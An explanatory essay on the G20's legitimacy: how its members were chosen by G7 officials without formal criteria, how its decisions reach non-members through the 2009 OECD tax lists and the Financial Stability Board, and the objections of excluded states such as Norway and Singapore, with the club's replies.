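# The G20's legitimacy: objections from excluded states and the club's responses

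## What is the G20, and who chose its members?

The Group of Twenty (G20) is an informal group of governments that meets to coordinate economic policy. Its members are 19 countries, the European Union and, since 2023, the African Union. The countries are the United States, Canada, Mexico, Brazil and Argentina in the Americas; the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Italy and Russia in Europe; China, Japan, South Korea, India, Indonesia, Turkey and Saudi Arabia in Asia; and only South Africa and Australia from the rest of the world. The leaders hold a summit roughly once a year, and their ministers and officials spend the preceding months preparing what the leaders will agree. In 2009 the leaders declared the G20 the "premier forum" for international economic cooperation. Most of the world's governments had no say in that declaration or in choosing the G20's members.

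The members' economic weight supports the title. Under South Africa's 2025 presidency, the official G20 site listed their share as 85 percent of world output, over 75 percent of trade and about two-thirds of world population. Such figures depend a good deal on how one counts the European Union. In *Emerging world order*, the political economist Robert Wade (2011) noted that the G20 then produced nearly 90 percent of world output if one included the whole EU, but 77 percent if one included only the EU states with their own seats. The population share also depends on who is counted. The 19 member countries have about 56 percent of the world's people, and including everyone in the European and African Unions raises the total to about 79 percent.

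Of the United Nations' 193 members, 174 have no G20 seat of their own. The European Union's seat covers 24 of those and the African Union's covers 53, which leaves 97 states that neither have a seat nor are represented through either union.

### From a finance ministers' meeting to a leaders' summit

The G20 began as a response to the Asian financial crisis, which broke out in Thailand in July 1997 and spread to South Korea, Indonesia and beyond. At the time, the G7, a club of seven rich democracies (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States), tried to steer the world economy. The political scientist Lora Anne Viola points out in *The G-20 and global financial regulation* that the states that mattered most in the crisis had no place in the G7 and very little voice in the international financial institutions.

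The G7 governments tried larger meetings before creating the G20. According to Dobson (2024) in *The G20 and its position within global governance*, a Group of 22 met in April 1998 and a Group of 33 met twice in the spring of 1999, but the G7 found 33 unwieldy and returned to a smaller group. The Group of 33 had included several African countries and some European ones outside the EU. The G20 was therefore larger than the G7 but smaller than the group just before it, and some governments that had attended in the spring were no longer included by winter.

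The G7 finance ministers announced the new group on 25 September 1999, and it first met in Berlin that December, with Canada's finance minister, Paul Martin, in the chair. Not all G7 members wanted the group. In *What Is the G20*, written two weeks before the Berlin meeting, John Kirton (1999) reported that France, with Italian support, opposed it because it feared the group would weaken the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble and was then headed by a Frenchman. Britain was lukewarm because its finance minister, Gordon Brown, was about to chair a new IMF committee with a similar role.

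The G20 was a meeting of finance ministers and central bank governors for nine years, until the crash of September 2008 led to a leaders' summit. According to Bradford and Coulibaly's *Strengthening cooperation for a changing world* (2025), the French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, and the president of the European Commission visited President George W. Bush at Camp David on 18 October, Bush announced the summit on 22 October, and the leaders met in Washington on 14 and 15 November. With three weeks to prepare, Bush invited the heads of government from an existing list, which G7 officials had drawn up for an "informal dialogue" among finance ministries. Sarkozy would have preferred a smaller group with shared values, according to Dobson, while Brazil, which chaired the finance ministers that year, wanted the G20 raised to leaders' level. By the following September, the leaders were calling their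 meeting the premier forum.

### Going down the list

The best-known account of how the members were chosen comes from Wade's 2011 article. In Wade's account, the American and Canadian finance ministers, Lawrence Summers and Paul Martin, started the initiative and two subordinates selected the countries. Timothy Geithner, who handled international affairs at the US Treasury, and Caio Koch-Weser of the German finance ministry spoke by telephone several times in 1999, each with a list of the world's countries and figures for output, population and trade. They ticked some countries, including South Africa and Argentina, and crossed out others, including Spain, Nigeria, Egypt and Colombia. The rest of the G7 then approved the list, and the invitations went out.

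People usually quote a shorter version of the story, "Canada in, Portugal out", which comes from Wade (2009), *From global imbalances to global reorganisations*. A lecture from the same year, Wade (2009), *How to Stop the Money Men from Taking Over the World*, has one telephone call instead of several, and Spain in place of Portugal. "Canada in" cannot have been a decision, since Canada already belonged to the G7 and its finance minister was one of the G20's founders. The phrase is best read as a rough description of the method, not as a transcript. A note in the 2011 article gives the source as a personal communication from Koch-Weser. One participant's recollection, passed on a decade later, is good evidence that two officials went through a list, but rather weak evidence of what they said about any particular country.

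Other writers credit different people. Dobson attributes the membership to Martin and Summers and their "back-of-the-envelope" calculations. The economist Biswajit Dhar, in *Looking Back at G20 after 25 Years* (The India Forum, 2023), also writes that Summers and Martin settled the list. He says Turkey, Australia, South Korea, Argentina and South Africa were added "after some bargaining", and Saudi Arabia was included for its leading role among oil exporters. These versions can be partly reconciled, because Geithner worked for Summers and they could both fairly claim the same work. The accounts still disagree about whether the United States worked mainly with Canada or Germany. In every version, G7 officials chose the members.

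Yashwant Sinha, India's finance minister in 1999, recalled in a newspaper column that Martin asked for a meeting on the G7's behalf, explained the plan and said that India was naturally the first emerging economy to approach. Mahapatra and Ghosh reprint the passage in *G20*. "Will India agree to become a member of the group?" Martin asked. Sinha agreed, and the two discussed which other countries should join. By Sinha's account, then, at least one newcomer was consulted on the list before it was final, but only after the G7 had chosen that newcomer.

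The G7 ministers wrote of "systemically significant economies" and promised to invite counterparts from "regions around the world", but they attached no threshold, formula or ranking to either phrase. The G20 later acknowledged on its website that it had no formal criteria for membership. Kirton's account of how members were chosen is the most useful because it dates from the time. Every draft list included China, but some left out Australia, South Korea, Turkey and Saudi Arabia. Saudi Arabia's "ample funding" secured its place. The founders held a place for Indonesia until it completed its transition to democracy and met G7 concerns about human rights; Kirton mentions no such test for China or Saudi Arabia. Malaysia claimed a seat, but some in the G7 preferred Thailand, partly because it had no currency controls. Neither was admitted, although the G20 was created in response to the financial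 crisis that had started in Thailand.

Wade tested whether systemic importance could explain the G20's membership and found that Argentina, Saudi Arabia and South Africa ranked outside the world's top twenty by population and by each of three measures of output. Regional balance can explain South Africa's inclusion, and oil can explain Saudi Arabia's. Wade argues that the United States wanted more of its allies at the table to offset the Europeans, and secured places for some fairly small ones. Nobody outside the process could have worked out the list from the published criterion, so an excluded government had no standard to cite in an appeal.

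### How the group works

The G20 has no treaty or charter. Viola describes an organisation without formal operating procedures, permanent staff or votes, whose meetings are off the record and whose decisions are not legally binding. The member that holds the presidency chairs the G20 for a year and does much of the work. The 19 member countries are divided into five groups that take turns holding the presidency, and the countries in each group decide among themselves which of them will serve. The European Union and the African Union are not part of this rotation. South Africa's term in 2025 completed the first full round, and the United States began the second.

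The country holding the presidency sets the priorities for its year, hosts the summit and sends the invitations, including those to guests, which are countries or organisations that attend without being members. Bradford and Coulibaly say there are usually six guest leaders, often from the host's own region. Two streams of meetings run through the year, one for finance ministers and central bank governors and the other for sherpas, the officials who prepare the summit for their leaders and handle most subjects outside finance. For continuity, the previous, current and next hosts work together as the troika.

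Officials draft much of the communiqué, a statement of what the leaders have agreed, before the leaders arrive. The group takes no votes, so every member has to accept the wording. Formally, that makes Argentina the equal of the United States, but by Wade's account the chair long had a habit of sending its proposals and draft communiqué to Washington first, though South Korea consulted more widely in 2010. Emerging economies also learned to use the consensus rule, as China did to keep unwelcome language on exchange rates out of the text. When members cannot agree, the text can record the split. The 2017 Hamburg declaration noted the American withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement and then stated that the other leaders regarded the agreement as irreversible.

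Governments decide for themselves whether to do what a G20 communiqué says. At the first summit, in 2008, the leaders promised not to introduce new trade protection, but the G20 had no means of enforcing the promise. Wade writes that some of them broke it almost immediately.

### No rule for joining, leaving or expulsion

The lack of a charter matters most when outsiders seek a place in the G20. Poland has wanted a seat since about 2009, and its president argued in 2010 that it had the world's eighteenth-largest economy. Mahapatra and Ghosh give its output in 2021 as over $655 billion, against $455 billion for Argentina and $415 billion for South Africa. But the G20 has no office that takes applications and no set threshold for membership, so Poland has had to lobby members one at a time. In March 2022, for example, a Polish minister suggested to the US trade representative that Russia should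 lose its place. The G20's leaders also had no written procedure to follow when they agreed to admit the African Union at their 2023 New Delhi summit. Nigeria and Egypt, both crossed off in Wade's story, became "permanent invitees" in 2025, according to Channel Africa's *Nigeria, Egypt join G20 as permanent invitees*; no charter defines what that status entitles them to.

The G20 has no rule for removing a member whose economy shrinks. CGD's *Overhaul the G-20 for the Sake of the G-172* (2010), an extract from a newspaper article, reports that the G7 decided at the outset that membership would be permanent. Members can also boycott a summit without losing their seats. President Trump boycotted the Johannesburg summit in November 2025, and days later the United States took over the G20 presidency.

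The G20 has no procedure for expelling a member. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, President Biden called for its removal from the group, but China objected, and without a consensus Russia stayed. No text obliges a host to invite every member, however, so a country can keep its seat and still be left out of meetings. When the United States called the first sherpas' meeting of its presidency, in December 2025, it invited every member except South Africa, as The Namibian's *SA not invited to first G20 meeting in US this month* reported.

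### Two universal bodies

Critics of the G20 usually have one of two older models in mind. The first is the United Nations General Assembly, which gives each of the 193 UN members one vote, so Nauru, with about twelve thousand people, has the same voting power as India. Under the UN Charter, the Assembly admits or expels states on the recommendation of the Security Council, whereas the G20 has no set procedure for either. Because votes are equal, a majority in the Assembly may represent a small minority of the world's people and an even smaller part of its economy, and the large powers have little reason to let such a majority direct their economic policy. Most Assembly resolutions are only recommendations in any case.

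The IMF weights its votes instead. Nearly every country belongs, and a member's votes depend mainly on its quota, the financial stake assigned to it, which roughly follows the size of its economy. This favours rich countries, and Wade notes that the United States alone holds enough votes to block the most important decisions. A board of about two dozen directors handles day-to-day business. A few large members have their own director, and the others form constituencies, groups of states represented by a single director. The World Bank, the IMF's sister institution, has a similar system, and its constituencies can include both rich and developing countries. Austria, for example, shared a constituency with developing countries, and it supported an increase in the Bank's capital around 2009 when the G7 opposed one.

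Compared with the IMF, the G20 is better for some countries and worse for others. Brazil and India each have a modest share of the vote at the IMF but, as Viola stresses, equal standing in the G20, including a turn as chair. Bolivia has a tiny vote at the IMF and a director whose job includes speaking for it, but it has neither in the G20.

This difference bears on the G20's legitimacy, which can mean either the right to govern or other people's acceptance that one has that right. Scholars commonly distinguish input legitimacy, which comes from who takes part in a decision and how, from output legitimacy, which comes from good results. Wade and Vestergaard (2012), in *The G20 has served its purpose and should be replaced*, fault the group on both: no formula for systemic importance would produce its list of members, and after the early coordination of stimulus spending it had, in their view,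 achieved remarkably little. The G20 Research Group in Toronto, which Kirton directs, disagrees. It holds that the composition Wade and Vestergaard reject has given the G20 substantial legitimacy since 1999, and that the group's performance has since added to it.

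## How do G20 decisions reach countries that are not in the room?

A state outside the G20 has a serious grievance only if the group's decisions reach it. Those decisions do not legally bind even the members, but they can reach outsiders by building political support for action by organisations that write rules and by national governments that control access to the world's largest markets. In 2010 Barbara Matthews, a former US Treasury attaché to the European Union, defended the group on the grounds that it does not make binding rules. She told GlobalCapital that the G20 "was never intended" as a body for setting rules and that its purpose was to generate political momentum, which seems right as a description of its design.

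Viola calls this "orchestration". The G20 has no authority of its own to delegate, so it "calls upon" bodies that already have authority, such as the IMF or the International Accounting Standards Board. Unlike a government that has delegated a task, it cannot take that authority back. The bodies can refuse its requests, but they probably have little reason to, since many of the governments making the requests also fund the work. At the London summit of April 2009, for instance, the leaders agreed to a large increase in the IMF's resources.

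A G20 decision reaches non-members in stages. The leaders endorse a standard that a technical body has written, or ask for a new one. That body, or a related one, checks which countries meet the standard and publishes the results as peer reviews or a list. G20 governments signal that a bad result will have consequences, perhaps a tax on payments to the country or closer scrutiny of its aid. The non-member, which had no say at the summit, must then decide whether to comply or accept those consequences. The clearest example is the 2009 campaign against tax secrecy.

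### The tax lists of April 2009

The tax standard came from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which then had 30 mostly rich members. Under the standard, a government had to hand over tax information that another government requested to enforce its own tax laws, and it could not refuse on the grounds of bank secrecy.

According to *The G20 and Tax Havens* (Lesage 2010), the OECD had tried to impose such rules before. Its 1998 report envisaged blacklists and coordinated sanctions. Small havens in the Caribbean and the Pacific lobbied against the plan, the Bush administration changed the American position in 2001, and critics faulted the OECD for ignoring two havens among its own members, Luxembourg and Switzerland. The OECD fell back on a Global Forum in which havens and rich countries negotiated as equals, but many havens were slow to keep the promises they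 made there. Tax scandals in Liechtenstein and Switzerland followed, and then the financial crisis. In October 2008 the French and German governments gathered 17 countries in Paris and called for new lists. The campaign was therefore under way before the G20's leaders first met, and the London summit later set a deadline for it.

The leaders' demands are in the G20's *Declaration on Strengthening the Financial System* (2009), issued on 2 April. On bank capital, the leaders wrote that "all G20 countries" should adopt the existing rules, known as Basel II. On tax, financial supervision and money laundering, they called on "all jurisdictions" to comply. They said they stood ready to act against those that fell short on tax transparency, and they listed six measures for governments to consider:

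- requiring taxpayers and financial institutions to disclose more about their dealings with the jurisdiction
- withholding tax on payments
- refusing tax deductions for payments to its residents
- reviewing tax treaties
- asking international institutions and regional development banks to review their investment policies
- giving more weight to tax transparency in aid programmes

On the same day, the OECD (2009) published a progress report that sorted 82 jurisdictions into three categories. Forty had "substantially implemented" the standard, which at that stage meant signing at least 12 agreements to exchange information. Another 38, which became known as the grey list, had committed to the standard but had not yet signed enough agreements. They included Singapore and Switzerland, which had no qualifying agreements. The last four, soon called the blacklist, had made no commitment. They were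 Costa Rica, the Philippines, Uruguay and Malaysia, which was listed for its offshore centre at Labuan.

The table compares these categories with the G20's membership. In *Strengthening the Framework for G-20 Engagement of Non-Members* (2010), a letter from the Global Governance Group, 23 small and medium-sized states asked the G20 to consult outsiders. The table also shows where the OECD had placed those states.

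| OECD category, 2 April 2009 | Jurisdictions | G20 countries | Signatories of the March 2010 letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantially implemented | 40 | 15 | 3: Barbados, New Zealand, United Arab Emirates |
| Committed, not yet substantially implemented (grey list) | 38 | 0 | 11: Bahamas, Bahrain, Brunei, Chile, Guatemala, Liechtenstein, Monaco, Panama, San Marino, Singapore, Switzerland |
| Not committed | 4 | 0 | 4: Costa Rica, Malaysia, Philippines, Uruguay |
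| Absent from the report | – | 4: Brazil, India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia | 5: Botswana, Jamaica, Qatar, Rwanda, Senegal |

All four blacklisted states signed the letter. About half of the 31 UN members in the two lower categories signed, compared with only eight of the roughly 140 other UN members outside the G20. The overlap is striking but does not prove a motive. The letter contains nothing about tax, and who signed must also have depended on whom Singapore approached. Cooper (2014), in *The G20 and Contested Global Governance*, treats the lists as a catalyst but adds that this issue alone could not explain the group's growth. Five of the signatories had never been listed by the OECD, which fits his reading.

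### Hong Kong in a footnote

In a radio interview in February 2010, Singapore's foreign minister, George Yeo, complained that Singapore and Switzerland had "unexpectedly" found themselves on the grey list "without prior consultations" (Singapore Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Transcript of Foreign Minister George Yeo's phone interview with Radio Australia Today*, 2010). He said the two countries had taken no part in the discussions and then had to react to the G20's decision. Hong Kong was in a very similar situation, he said, but stayed off the list because it "had China to look after its interest".

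The claim about Hong Kong is well supported. The OECD placed China in the top category, with a footnote excluding its Special Administrative Regions, Hong Kong and Macao, "which have committed to implement" the standard. The OECD put Singapore on the grey list because it had committed to the standard but not implemented it. The OECD's June briefing, *Countering Offshore Tax Evasion* (2009), described Hong Kong and Singapore together, saying that neither had been prepared to endorse the standard in 1998 and that both now promised to change their laws within the year. It also counted 84 jurisdictions in its survey, two more than the 82 named in its categories, and the difference is Hong Kong and Macao.

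Press accounts make it reasonably clear how the footnote got there. President Sarkozy wanted the list published and President Hu Jintao opposed it. MercoPress' *Last minute agreement on tax havens completes G20 agenda* (2009) describes President Obama drawing them into a corner of the conference hall to broker a compromise, under which the G20 would promise action but only "note" the list. Lesage adds that the deal also covered where China was placed, and that the British hosts cared more about the money China had promised the IMF. He finds it strange that G20 leaders could adjust an OECD list on the spot, and thinks that Hong Kong and Macao probably belonged on the grey list. The softer verb did little for anyone else, as DW's *Tax havens* (2009) reported the next day that the G20 had endorsed the lists.

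Yeo's claim about consultation needs more qualification. Switzerland had made the same protest in April 2009, and the OECD's secretary-general, Angel Gurría, answered it in a letter that Swissinfo obtained (*OECD seeks to heal tax rift with Switzerland*). Gurría wrote that Switzerland had filled in the survey's questionnaires between 2004 and 2008, and that the OECD had told all 84 jurisdictions about the 12-agreement measure. If so, Singapore also knew about the survey and how the OECD would score it. But it had no part in deciding to publish the results at a summit, beside a list of penalties, and neither did Switzerland, although it belonged to the OECD. Switzerland later blocked a transfer in the OECD's budget, with support from Austria, Belgium and Luxembourg. According to Swissinfo, it would relent only if the OECD promised to tell it when the organisation sent documents to the G20.

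Those three allies were EU members and so were indirectly represented in the G20, but all three were still on the grey list. According to Lesage, the EU's representatives in London let the publication go ahead although it contradicted wording the Union had agreed before the summit. He doubts that the Commission and a rotating president would veto something that the large EU states in the G20 wanted. Representation through the Union therefore did not give these small states the protection that China's own seat gave Hong Kong.

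Not every territory with a powerful patron escaped. The Global Governance Program in Toronto counts the Channel Islands and the Virgin Islands among those that did. Jersey, Guernsey and the US Virgin Islands were in the top category, but the British Virgin Islands were on the grey list with six other British territories, including Bermuda and the Cayman Islands, even though Britain's prime minister chaired the summit. A seat gave a government the chance to protect its dependants, but Britain mostly did not take it. The G20's own members were treated more gently. Luxembourg's prime minister, Jean-Claude Juncker, complained that US states with tax-friendly laws had escaped listing. Gurría conceded that some G20 members were missing from the report because the Global Forum had never surveyed them.

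### Did the lists work?

Defenders of the lists can answer that requests alone had failed, and the OECD's figures support them. Of the 38 jurisdictions on the grey list, 27 had made their commitments in 2007 or earlier, and 15 of those had signed no qualifying agreements by April 2009. San Marino had committed in 2000 and Panama in 2002. Singapore, by contrast, committed only in 2009, as did Switzerland and the other six financial centres that the OECD had not classed as tax havens.

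Governments moved quickly after the summit. By 7 April all four blacklisted states had committed to the OECD's tax standards and promised to propose the necessary legislation that year, according to the OECD's statement in Scoop's *Four More Countries Commit To OECD Tax Standards*. The Financial Express' *OECD names, shames tax havens* (2009) reported that Uruguay had also protested that its listing was a mistake. In September the G20's finance ministers said they would be ready to use countermeasures from March 2010. Switzerland signed its twelfth agreement that month, six months after it began, according to the Swiss government's *Switzerland removed from OECD ‘grey list’* (2009). By June 2010 only 14 jurisdictions remained on the grey list, and the blacklist was empty.

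Lesage considered the threshold of 12 signed agreements arbitrary and too low to produce a working global system. Switzerland reached it by signing with Qatar, and Singapore by signing with France. Euromoney's *Singapore not yet stainless in private banking* pointed out that the United States was not among Singapore's twelve partners. Even under an agreement, a tax authority had to make a detailed case to get an answer, and sometimes the information hardly existed. In January 2010 Jeffrey Owens, the OECD's head of tax, himself said that the top category could not be described as a "white" list. The lists demonstrably changed the behaviour of governments that had refused or stalled for a decade. Their effect on tax evasion is a separate question, and in June 2009 the OECD said it was too early to judge whether most of the new agreements worked.

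The G20 deserves only part of the credit. The United States was already fighting the Swiss bank UBS for the names of American clients, and Switzerland eased its secrecy rules two weeks before the London summit, under pressure from Washington, Berlin and Paris. But Switzerland had hoped the change would keep it off the grey list, so the coming summit added to the pressure. Lesage thinks the havens' fear of a list backed by the largest economies had a major effect, and the timing supports his view.

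Countries outside the G20 eventually gained a larger role in the process. The Global Forum expanded to 89 members after the summit and now has 174, according to the OECD. It began a three-year round of peer reviews covering rich countries as well as tax havens, which at least gave outsiders a place to ask about Delaware or Hong Kong.

### The Financial Stability Board

Bank rules spread less visibly, through international bodies. In London the leaders also turned the Financial Stability Forum, which the G7 had created, into the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of finance ministries, central banks and regulators. They asked the Basel Committee, which writes the international rules on bank capital, to review the minimum levels. They also asked the FSB and the IMF to assess how far "relevant jurisdictions" followed the standards, and told the FSB to develop measures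 to encourage compliance.

The *Charter of the Financial Stability Board* (2012) lists the members of the FSB, which reports to the G20. They include authorities from all 19 G20 countries and the EU, plus five other jurisdictions: Hong Kong, the Netherlands, Singapore, Spain and Switzerland. The IMF, the World Bank and several standard-setting bodies are also members. Members promise to apply international financial standards and to submit to peer review. The Plenary makes all decisions by consensus. According to the FSB's *Organisational Structure and Governance*, it has 59 representatives from the member jurisdictions.

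A country outside the Financial Stability Board (FSB) has not promised to follow the standards, but its banks must satisfy supervisors who apply them if they want to open in London or New York. The IMF and the World Bank also publish assessments of national financial systems, which investors and lenders can read. One FSB committee is responsible for encouraging "global adherence" to supervisory standards. The effect of this pressure is harder to trace than that of a grey list, partly because many governments would want sound banks anyway.

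Singapore and Switzerland had Plenary seats and helped make the rules on bank regulation. Cooper describes Singapore as "a rule maker, not a rule taker" on these questions, and puts Switzerland in the same position. The charter allocates seats partly by the size of a jurisdiction's economy and partly by its financial market activity, which is large in both countries. The two governments that complained most audibly about the tax lists therefore already had roughly the kind of say in bank regulation that Yeo wanted them to have on other subjects where they had a major stake. Hong Kong also had its own seat, in addition to China's.

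The Financial Stability Board (FSB) set up six regional consultative groups in 2011 to include non-members. They extend the board's reach to 70 more jurisdictions, according to the FSB (2026). An official from a member and one from a non-member co-chair each group. The Bank of Jamaica's deputy governor, for example, co-chairs the Americas group with a governor of the US Federal Reserve. The FSB's *Regional Consultative Groups (RCGs)* says the groups exist to discuss the board's initiatives with non-members, promote international financial policies within each region, and let the regions share their views on risks and on the board's plans. Bolivia, which has no G20 seat, can share its views through its group, but it has no part in the decisions of the board's Plenary, which the group is meant to help carry out. Bangladesh and Ethiopia appear in none of the six groups.

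For African countries, a hearing may be a poor substitute for a seat on the board. South Africa is the only sub-Saharan member. Danny Bradlow, a law professor at the University of Pretoria, told GlobalCapital in 2010 that South Africa was unlikely to be able or willing to speak for the continent on financial regulation. He said its banking system was so much more sophisticated than its neighbours' that it would need very different rules.

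### Where the reach stops

Cooper asks whether the G20 can "impose its will on countries that do not belong to the group". In 2009 it could, where those countries depended on customers in G20 economies. Singapore and Switzerland could not ignore a tax on payments to their banks. A country with few foreign depositors would have had much less to fear, except perhaps the loss of aid. In every case the penalties depended on national governments. The OECD said it had no power to impose sanctions, and the FSB's charter states that it is not intended to create legal rights or obligations.

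The members' own compliance is another weak point. In November 2025 Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), wrote to the G20 leaders about significant gaps in carrying out agreed reforms. According to A&O Shearman's *FSB Chair issues letter to G20 leaders on priorities for financial stability* (2025), the board planned to examine where members and others had failed to apply standards such as the Basel III banking rules fully and on time. The consensus rule also lets a large member stop new work before it reaches any country. The FSB shelved further climate policy work in July 2025 after American pushback, according to Regulation Asia's *Financial Stability Board*.

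The Financial Stability Board (FSB) needs the help of non-members on some subjects. In August 2026, when it appointed the governor of the Saudi central bank to oversee its regional engagement, it acknowledged that it could make meaningful progress on crypto-assets, stablecoins and cross-border payments only if it had a good understanding of developments in non-member jurisdictions (FSB, 2026).

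## What would make a self-selected club legitimate?

Governments affected by G20 decisions can reasonably ask what right the group has to make them. Legitimacy here means a right to govern, which a group can lack even when everyone does as it asks. Kirton (2019) defends the group in *The G20's Growing Legitimacy* but fairly states the usual charge that it is a self-selected, arbitrary set of big powers, with no legal foundation and no wider body of states to which it answers. This charge combines four complaints: nobody authorised the group, most states are excluded, it answers to no wider body, and its membership follows no consistent criterion.

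Each complaint can be true without the others. Every UN member accepted the Security Council's authority by signing the Charter, but only 15 states sit on the Council, so it has consent without broad representation. The African Union's admission in 2023 made the G20 more representative, but nobody outside the group had authorised it. A club of the world's 20 largest economies, chosen by a published rule, would not be arbitrary, but it would exclude most countries. Defenders of the G20 often respond to one complaint with a good answer to a different one.

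### Nobody authorised it

The argument from consent has two premises. The first is that a body may set rules for a state only if that state has agreed, either directly or by joining an organisation with the power to set them. The second is that the G20 sets rules for states that have not agreed in either way. If both premises are true, the G20 exceeds its authority, however sensible its rules may be.

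Jonas Gahr Støre, then Norway's foreign minister, made this argument in 2010. In *Norway Takes Aim at G-20*, a Spiegel Online interview just before the Toronto summit, he contrasted the G20 with the UN, the World Bank and the IMF, which governments had set up with clear mandates. He called the G20 "a self-appointed group" without a mandate and said that "no one needs a new Congress of Vienna", the meeting of 1814–15 at which Europe's great powers redrew the map after Napoleon's defeat. He also called it one of the greatest setbacks for international cooperation since the Second World War. In an Ottawa Citizen op-ed, excerpted in the Council of Canadians' *‘The G20 lacks legitimacy’, says Norway’s foreign minister*, he based the same complaint on international law and predicted that the G20 would "quickly find itself stymied" if it imposed decisions on the majority of countries.

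By October Støre had softened his comparison of the G20 to the Congress of Vienna. In *Global Megatrends in a Multipolar World*, a speech in Oslo, Støre (2010) thanked the G20 for calming the markets and said it was trying to keep the present order from collapsing, whereas the Congress had set out to restore an old one. He still objected that no international body had appointed the G20, and that when Norway came to the IMF or the UN the decisions "may be pre-cooked". He said people might take him for a minister who "terribly regrets" being left out, and conceded that this was "probably true".

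Støre was an interested party. In September 2009 he had suggested that the Nordic countries share a place in the G20 because together they were among the world's ten strongest economies, as The Barents Observer's *Nordic countries ought to be part of G20* reported. Two months later the idea had no political momentum, according to Development Today's *Lukewarm on proposal for a Nordic G20 seat* (2009). His argument could still be sound, since his motives do not affect whether either premise is true.

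Defenders of the G20 most often point to its results. In *Legitimacy vs Effectiveness for the G20*, a paper for the London institute Chatham House, Subacchi and Pickford (2011) credit the early summits with helping to avoid a global depression. Kirton goes further, saying the G20 stopped the crisis of 2008–09, kept Europe's debt crisis from going global and prevented any new financial crisis up to late 2019. The last claim is very hard to test, since nobody knows what would have happened without the G20. Even if all these claims are true, they mostly leave the consent argument unanswered, because they show that the group was useful, not that anyone had agreed to it.

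The one exception is an emergency, when people may act for others without waiting for permission, as a passer-by may break down the door of a burning house. This exception fits the autumn of 2008 fairly well, but it does not cover a permanent body whose agenda runs from corruption to climate change, which is what Støre opposed. Subacchi and Pickford similarly observe that governments put the question of legitimacy aside in the rush of 2008, and that it became more important as the agenda grew.

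A better reply, from Amar Bhattacharya, disputes the second premise. Bhattacharya directed the G24, a group that coordinates developing countries' positions at the IMF and World Bank and includes some G20 members, such as India and Brazil. *Developing countries downplay G20 legitimacy concerns* (Ogier, 2011) reported that in November 2011 he agreed that the G20 was self-selected and had "a fundamental legitimacy issue". He thought its members could still do valuable work by coordinating their own policies and pushing for reform of the IMF and the World Bank, but "the final decision must go to universal organizations". If the G20 kept to that, it would set no rules for outsiders and would not need their consent, just as a group of shareholders needs nobody's permission to agree on how they will vote.

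This answers the charge if the universal organisation really decides, but sometimes it hardly does. G20 countries held about 69 percent of IMF quotas in 2019, according to figures in *G-group legitimacy in global governance* (Blom, 2022). That is enough to carry ordinary decisions, though not the most important ones, which need a larger majority. And no universal body voted on the 2009 tax lists.

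Kirton also argues that countries which ask to join the G20 show that they consider it legitimate, or would if it admitted them. This argument is weak because a request to join shows only that a government thinks the G20 matters. It doesn't endorse the G20, just as people who campaign for the vote are not endorsing the government that denies it to them.

### Most states are missing

The second charge rests on the principle that those affected by a decision should have a say in it, at least through a representative. G20 decisions affect the 97 UN members that have neither a seat nor a regional union in the group, so by this principle the G20 wrongs them by deciding without them. Støre added that even the existing seats represented very little. He told Spiegel Online that South Africa did not represent Africa and Saudi Arabia did not represent the Arab world, while the EU had its own seat in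 addition to four member states with seats and two more as observers. The African Union has since gained a seat, which partly addresses that complaint.

The G20 could stay small and still represent nearly every country if countries shared seats, as they do on the board of the IMF, which has 191 members. Støre wanted this arrangement, and said in Oslo, "I do not favour a G192." The usual reply to excluded states is that the group has to be small. "We cannot have 192 countries at the table," Bhattacharya said, and Donald Kaberuka, then president of the African Development Bank, told Ogier much the same. They were right, but Støre had not proposed seating every country. The need for a small group justifies having about twenty seats, but not giving 19 of them to single countries that speak only for themselves.

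Subacchi and Pickford offer a more careful version of this reply. They see a "clear trade-off" between the G20's efficiency and its legitimacy, because a group that works by consensus will find it harder to agree if more governments take part. This is plausible but not demonstrated, since they relied on published material and discussions with policy-makers and did not compare larger and smaller groups. They add that more legitimacy may mean less efficiency "at least in the short run", but that a more representative G20 could turn out to be more effective, because governments are reluctant to carry out the decisions of a self-selected group.

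These two statements are compatible because efficiency can mean reaching an agreement or getting it carried out. Adding participants slows negotiations but may make outsiders more willing to cooperate afterwards. In November 2008 speed mattered most, and members could carry out much of what they agreed, such as higher public spending, by themselves. The 2009 tax campaign needed outsiders to act, and the G20 relied on the threat of penalties instead of willing cooperation.

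A small membership does not guarantee agreement. The G20 tried and failed to make progress on climate change before the Cancún conference of December 2010. Subacchi and Pickford suggest that the lack of legitimacy slows the group down, because without it the G20 can decide only by consensus, which takes long discussions and large compromises among such different governments. On that view, a G20 with a stronger mandate might be able to take votes.

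Defenders of the G20 also often compare it with the G7. Blom calculates that the G7's share of world output fell from 67 percent in 1986 to 45 percent in 2019, while the G20 countries' share held steady at about 78 percent. Støre himself called the G20 more representative than the G7. The comparison is a good argument against putting the G7 back in charge, but it doesn't address the exclusion of Bolivia, which has never belonged to either group.

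Defenders also cite the members' combined weight, usually put at 85 percent of the world economy. Jack Boorman, a former senior IMF official, pointed out to Ogier that this still leaves out some 167 countries. The deeper problem is that output measures a country's power to affect others, while the objection concerns the countries affected. Economic weight is a good reason to think the G20 has the right members for steadying the world economy but, as Subacchi told Ogier at the time, a poor one for thinking they can speak for low-income countries on development.

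### It answers to no wider body

Governments that exercise power over others should have to answer to them, and the G20 does not answer to non-members. How serious this is depends on what "answering" involves. The political scientist Robert Keohane, whom Kirton quotes, says it requires three things: standards that the powerful are expected to meet, information about whether they have met them, and penalties that those they answer to can impose if they have not.

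The G20 partly satisfies this test. Its communiqués contain promises that anyone can check, and researchers in Toronto publish reports on whether members have kept them. But Jamaica cannot penalize the G20 for breaking them. Voters in the G20's democracies can remove their leaders, but they are unlikely to do so over a summit's effects on Jamaica. Luc Lamprière of Oxfam France said in 2011 that each leader was responsible to their own population, while their decisions had "important consequences for the whole planet".

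Subacchi and Pickford's answer is "legitimacy by proxy". They thought a fight over membership would be a distraction in the middle of an economic crisis, so they proposed improvements that did not depend on changing it. They said the G20 should set measurable goals, publish the advice it receives, submit to an independent audit of its promises, and push for a fairer distribution of power within the IMF, which does much of the G20's economic analysis. An audit would have found, for example, that Germany, India, Japan and Saudi Arabia had not ratified the UN Convention against Corruption by the end of March 2011, although G20 leaders had promised in Seoul the previous November to ratify it and lead by example. The auditor would need to be independent because of what they call "peer protectionism", in which governments review each other gently and expect the same in return.

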